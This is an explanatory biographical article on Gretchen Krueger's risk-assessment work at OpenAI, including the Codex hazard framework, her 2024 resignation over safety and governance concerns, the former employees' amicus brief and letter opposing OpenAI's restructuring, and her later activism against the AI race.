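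*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) sets out the method OpenAI used to assess such risks. Heidy Khlaaf and Pamela Mishkin were the primary authors, and Krueger was fourth of five. The method adapts hazard analysis, which engineers use for systems whose failure could kill people. Engineers normally know roughly how their system can fail, but nobody knew this about Codex, so the first step was to find out what it could do. Codex could handle two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, and it failed every test that required several processes to run correctly at once.

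The assessors then list what could go wrong and rate each hazard for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The usual severity scales cover death, injury and environmental damage. Khlaaf and colleagues added harms that language models might cause, such as manipulation, radicalization and discrimination. The two ratings together determine what the company should do:

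| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review |
| 2: critical | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review |
| 3: major | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
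| 4: minor | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

One of their examples is biased code. Someone asks Codex for a program that classifies people by gender, and it suggests code that allows only two genders. The application then misgenders some of its users. If programmers take such suggestions for the standard approach, the same assumption can spread to other software. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard 2B, critical and probable, which means the company must stop operations and fix the problem immediately.

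Next, they listed ways to control the hazard. OpenAI could restrict how customers use Codex, block some of its suggestions, document its limitations and choose its training data more carefully. With these controls, they lowered the rating to 2C. The harm would be just as severe but would happen only occasionally, so senior managers could decide to accept the risk. The last step is to verify through red teaming and repeated evaluation that the controls work.

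The weak point is the move from B to C, which takes the hazard from "stop" to "senior managers decide". Khlaaf and colleagues gave no measurements to support it. They said numerical probabilities were not always available for such new systems, and that it was still an open question how much each control reduces risk. The severity rating is also debatable, because their definition of "critical" refers to discriminatory harm that may put several people in hospital. A wrong gender in a database fits better as an error affecting many people, which the same category also covers.

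Ratings can also go out of date. Khlaaf and colleagues thought Codex was unlikely to help someone build a weapons system because it could handle only small, tightly specified tasks, but they warned that this risk could rise as the model advanced. The framework is still useful because assessors must write down their reasons, so a later reader can see which ones no longer hold.

Interpreting and classifying the model's outputs also took a lot of expert labor. Later researchers have automated some of this work. For *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful coding requests, people judged a sample of models' answers, and the researchers trained a program on those judgments to classify the rest.

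### Later models and long lists of names

In April 2022, OpenAI previewed DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI also published *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations*, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. One risk the document describes is that even a harmless preview could encourage others to invest in similar technology. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page credits Krueger among 19 people under a single heading that covers communications, policy, legal work, operations, safety and security.

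Later that year OpenAI changed how DALL·E 2 handled prompts such as "firefighter", which describe a person without giving race or gender. The company reported in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. According to a New Scientist headline, the tool was adding "black" or "female" to some prompts.

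The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists Krueger among 42 people who worked on the system card and the analysis of broader impacts. The names are in alphabetical order, so her position does not reflect how much she did. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that searched the web to answer questions, lists her fourteenth of 18 authors.

These credits show that Krueger took part in OpenAI's major releases for several years, but only the GPT-3 paper describes what she did. Her name appears high in the author list of *Evaluating CLIP*, which suggests she had a large role in that study. It would be wrong to credit her personally with the findings on Codex or GPT-4, or to blame her for what those studies missed.

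Newer documents can give even less information about individuals. OpenAI's *GPT-4o image generation system card addendum* lists only "OpenAI" as its author. By 2026 the company was publishing system cards on a separate deployment safety website. One of them, the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), describes the safeguards carried over from the previous version and those added for new risks.

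### Company staff as judges of their own products

One objection to all these studies is that OpenAI's employees were assessing products that OpenAI wanted to release. Even honest employees might choose easier tests or find it hard to recommend a delay. The company also decided when they could start and what to do with their findings.

OpenAI knew about GPT-3's biases but still offered it to selected businesses, according to a 2022 Vox article in the AI Incident Database. The reporter asked Agarwal whether it made sense for companies to be using the model while scholars were still testing it for bias. Agarwal replied that OpenAI's strategy so far had been to do both in parallel, and that this might need to change. Vox considered the more cautious release of DALL·E 2 an improvement.

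In the researchers' defense, they could study models before most outsiders had access, and they published results that embarrassed their employer. One was that its software had labeled 14% of Black people's faces as non-human, which a company trying to hide its problems would be unlikely to report. Agarwal and colleagues asked other researchers to develop broader tests, and Khlaaf and colleagues recommended paying outsiders to find bias.

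Publishing bad results does not give anyone outside the company the power to act on them. Khlaaf and colleagues wanted assessors with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law, but did not require any of them to be independent and left the hardest decisions to senior managers. Krueger had helped make the case for third-party audits in 2020, and it applies to these assessments too.

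The CLIP study is the easiest to check. OpenAI published CLIP's code and trained weights, so other researchers could run similar tests with their own labels. They could use Codex only through OpenAI's service or a product built on it, and Khlaaf and colleagues published full ratings for only three sample hazards.

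## Resignation in May 2024 and public positions since

Krueger resigned from OpenAI on May 14, 2024, and announced it on X eight days later. According to Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024), she wrote that she had quit a few hours before hearing that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike were leaving, and that she had decided independently. She said she shared their concerns but had others too. Sutskever and Leike had led the Superalignment team, which worked on safeguards to keep AGI from going rogue. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Two other safety researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had quit in the months before Krueger resigned.

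Krueger thought OpenAI needed to improve its decision-making, accountability, transparency, documentation and policy enforcement. She also wanted it to take more care in using its own technology and do more about the effects on inequality, rights and the environment. She had already dealt with these topics at AI Now and in her papers on verifiable claims. The posts that Business Insider quoted describe no incidents, so they don't show what had gone wrong inside the company or how badly.

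Leike's complaint was narrower. He accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety and said his team had been "struggling for compute", or computing power for its research. OpenAI could have addressed much of his complaint by giving Superalignment more computing power, but most of Krueger's concerns would have remained, because a well-funded safety team can still work for a company that keeps poor records and ignores its own rules. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

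Krueger also asked people not to misread these concerns as "narrow, speculative, or disconnected". The words fit a long-running quarrel among critics of AI, in which some who study bias and labor think talk of catastrophe is speculative, and some who fear catastrophe think bias is a narrow issue. She warned that technology companies can divide and so weaken the people trying to hold them to account, and said she cared deeply about preventing this. She did not accuse OpenAI of a particular attempt to divide its critics.

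### The former employees' brief

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control and turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. The new corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would own some of its shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

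On April 11, 2025, Krueger and eleven other former OpenAI employees asked the court to accept an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In an amicus brief, people outside a lawsuit offer the judge information or arguments. Musk had helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit mission. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the former employees' request. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reported that most of the twelve had worked on AI safety, alignment or policy.

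The group argued that a nonprofit with a duty to the public should keep control of the powerful systems OpenAI hoped to build, and that OpenAI had promised its staff this. They recounted meetings, memos and assurances from their time at the company and relied heavily on its charter. They accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them.

One of the twelve, Todor Markov, went further in a personal declaration, calling Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about agreements that barred departing staff from ever criticizing the company. Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose money if Musk won. His declaration is not evidence of what Krueger thought of Altman.

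OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere," that its mission would stay the same, and that the company was adopting the same corporate form as Anthropic and xAI. The reply missed the group's main point, that a nonprofit can survive with its mission intact on paper and still lose control of the business.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, though she did not find that the twelve were wrong. She wrote in a footnote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues. OpenAI had asked her to dismiss some of Musk's claims, and at that stage a judge generally asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it had happened. Employees' memories of meetings have little bearing on that question. Musk could instead have called the twelve as witnesses, and OpenAI's lawyers could then have questioned them. Gonzalez Rogers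 had accepted an earlier brief from Encode, an advocacy group, but it concerned Musk's request to halt the restructuring before trial, and courts weigh facts and the public interest when deciding such requests.

### The letter to two attorneys general

Krueger next signed *Not for Private Gain*, a letter published on April 23, 2025. It asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, who could stop the plan, to preserve nonprofit control. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine former OpenAI employees among more than 30 signatories. The signature page lists ten, including Page Hedley, whose name comes first. Five of the ten, including Krueger, had also joined the brief.

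The signatories came from both sides of the quarrel that Krueger had worried about. They included Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. There is no evidence that Krueger recruited either of them or wrote any of the letter, so its arguments are best credited to the group.

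They started from OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity, which was also its legal purpose. Building AGI was one way to pursue the mission, and in some circumstances the mission might require OpenAI to stop. Under nonprofit control, either attorney general could enforce the mission. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they have a financial reason to favor profit.

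OpenAI's promise of "one of the best resourced non-profits in history" did not persuade them. They asked readers to imagine a nonprofit devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology that controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943 and sold it to a business to fund other charitable work. They argued that no price would make up for the lost control, because the money could not buy back the same influence.

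OpenAI's main justification for the plan was that its competitors could offer investors and staff ordinary shares and it could not. The signatories replied that an advantage over competitors serves the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI building AGI first. They doubted this, citing reports that the company had rushed safety tests and broken a promise to give the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power. They argued that OpenAI differed from its competitors mainly in its legal duty to the public, which the plan would remove.

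They also distinguished removing the cap on investors' returns from removing nonprofit control, which OpenAI had treated as one change. Investors wanted a simpler capital structure and found the cap unfamiliar, but OpenAI had not explained why removing it required removing nonprofit control as well. This was probably their best argument, and OpenAI's next plan supported it by dropping the cap while keeping a form of nonprofit control.

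The letter's argument is weaker on how well nonprofit control had worked so far. The signatories conceded that the existing safeguards had apparently not been enough to stop management from trying to remove them, so they asked for a more independent board with its own staff, budget and expertise. They accepted that the structure put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, but did not estimate how much money the company could raise if it kept the structure.

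An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the nonprofit would "be strengthened" and would grow along with the business. The spokesperson added that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. The group behind the letter replied that none of the signatories from OpenAI worked there.

### How the restructuring ended

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the decision followed talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general.

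A week later, five people, not including Krueger, wrote to the attorneys general again under the letter's name. Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that "control" might mean only the power to choose the corporation's directors. If the nonprofit fired a director for putting profit first, the replacement would have the same legal duty to weigh profit against the mission and might make the same choice. Shareholders could in theory enforce a public benefit corporation's mission, but the five knew of no reported case of this in Delaware, where such corporations had existed for more than a decade. The five wanted the new company's founding documents to put the mission above shareholders' interests.

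They got part of this. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main conditions. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, may not sit on the corporation's board.

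Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which four people signed and Krueger did not, compared the result with OpenAI's earlier structure and its original plan:

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors, can remove them, and can block a model's release |
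| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing and assist a safety-conscious rival | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but not in the certificate of incorporation |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold |

The four called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. They worried mainly that, with one exception, the same people sat on both boards. The nonprofit's directors would therefore supervise themselves, and their power to fire the corporation's directors would mean little if they were loyal mainly to the corporation. The attorneys general required the nonprofit to have at least two directors from outside the corporation's board within a year, which is still few. Other shareholders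 can also remove the corporation's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

Another problem is that the nonprofit's right to extra shares pays off only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This gives the body that can stop a dangerous release a financial reason to want fast growth.

OpenAI described the outcome more favorably. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control" and holds shares worth about $130 billion. OpenAI initially committed $25 billion in philanthropic spending to curing diseases and to technical work to make society more resilient to AI. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. That slightly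 overstates the case. The nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days, which suggests that its legal powers were real but hard to use.

Taylor is right about who appoints the directors. But the nonprofit used to manage the whole business, and it can now veto one class of decisions. Lobbying, for example, falls outside the rule that the mission comes first, unless it counts as a safety and security issue.

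The letter's contribution is hard to judge. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, six months before the letter, and a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups was pressing Bonta at the same time. The letter publicly set out what the nonprofit stood to lose. Several of the final conditions match the letter's requests, but the attorneys general could have reached them without it.

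Musk's lawsuit did less to settle the matter. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found on May 18, 2026 that he had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case. The jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk had asked the court to award up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and undo the for-profit structure.

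Judge Gonzalez Rogers also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, an early investor in OpenAI (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). She thought there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding on timing, which will make it harder to overturn. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The verdict neither supports nor undermines what the former employees had said about OpenAI's promises.

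### Work against the AI race

According to her Berkman Klein Center profile, Krueger now focuses on supporting people who resist the race to develop ever more powerful AI and to drive its adoption "in all aspects of society". Because this description includes adoption, it also covers a school that declines to use a chatbot, even though that decision has almost no effect on how capable the next model is.

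Her rejection of inevitability is a more basic disagreement with OpenAI than anything in the letter. Altman's original case for the company assumed that somebody would almost certainly build AI. If several companies reason this way, each has grounds to hurry, and their hurry then seems to prove that nobody can stop. Someone who rejects that premise can ask whether anyone should build the technology at all. *Not for Private Gain* instead addresses who should control the company building it, and says in a footnote that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly. Krueger can consistently support both efforts, since a company that keeps racing is less dangerous if someone can hold it to account.

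One objection is that if one company holds back, the others can still continue. It is also easier to say that AGI is not inevitable than to show how to prevent it, and Krueger's profile does not include a plan for doing so.

Evitable, the nonprofit that her brother founded and where she volunteers, does propose one. Its core message is that AI is "not inevitable, it is a political choice". It wants to stop or slow AI progress, and argues that an indefinite pause is feasible without mass surveillance or central control over AI. One method it suggests is a robust international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. This approach is appealing because factories are much easier to find than software, but governments would still have to trust that no one was hiding chips, and would have to give up whatever else those chips do. Evitable does not explain in its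 fundraising appeal how governments would manage either.

The organization thinks most current AI safety research is unlikely to be enough if it proves hard to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It also worries about dangers this research would not fix, such as people gradually losing influence as AI takes over more of what they do. It therefore tries to shape public opinion. In 2026 it planned to start with articles, videos and media appearances, then form coalitions with other groups, and finally make AI a prominent issue before the US midterm elections in November. It hoped the vote would be a "referendum" on whether frontier AI development should continue.

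Evitable acknowledged that the campaign could backfire by making AI a partisan issue or damaging the reputation of others who work on AI safety. To reduce these risks, it promised careful fact-checking, political balance in its hiring and funding, and red teaming of its own messages. When it wrote the appeal, it was funding itself and had about $40,000 in tentative commitments from private donors.

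Krueger's profile shows that she shares Evitable's opposition to the race and to the idea that AI is inevitable. Neither the profile nor the appeal says whether she also supports an indefinite pause or the removal of advanced chips.
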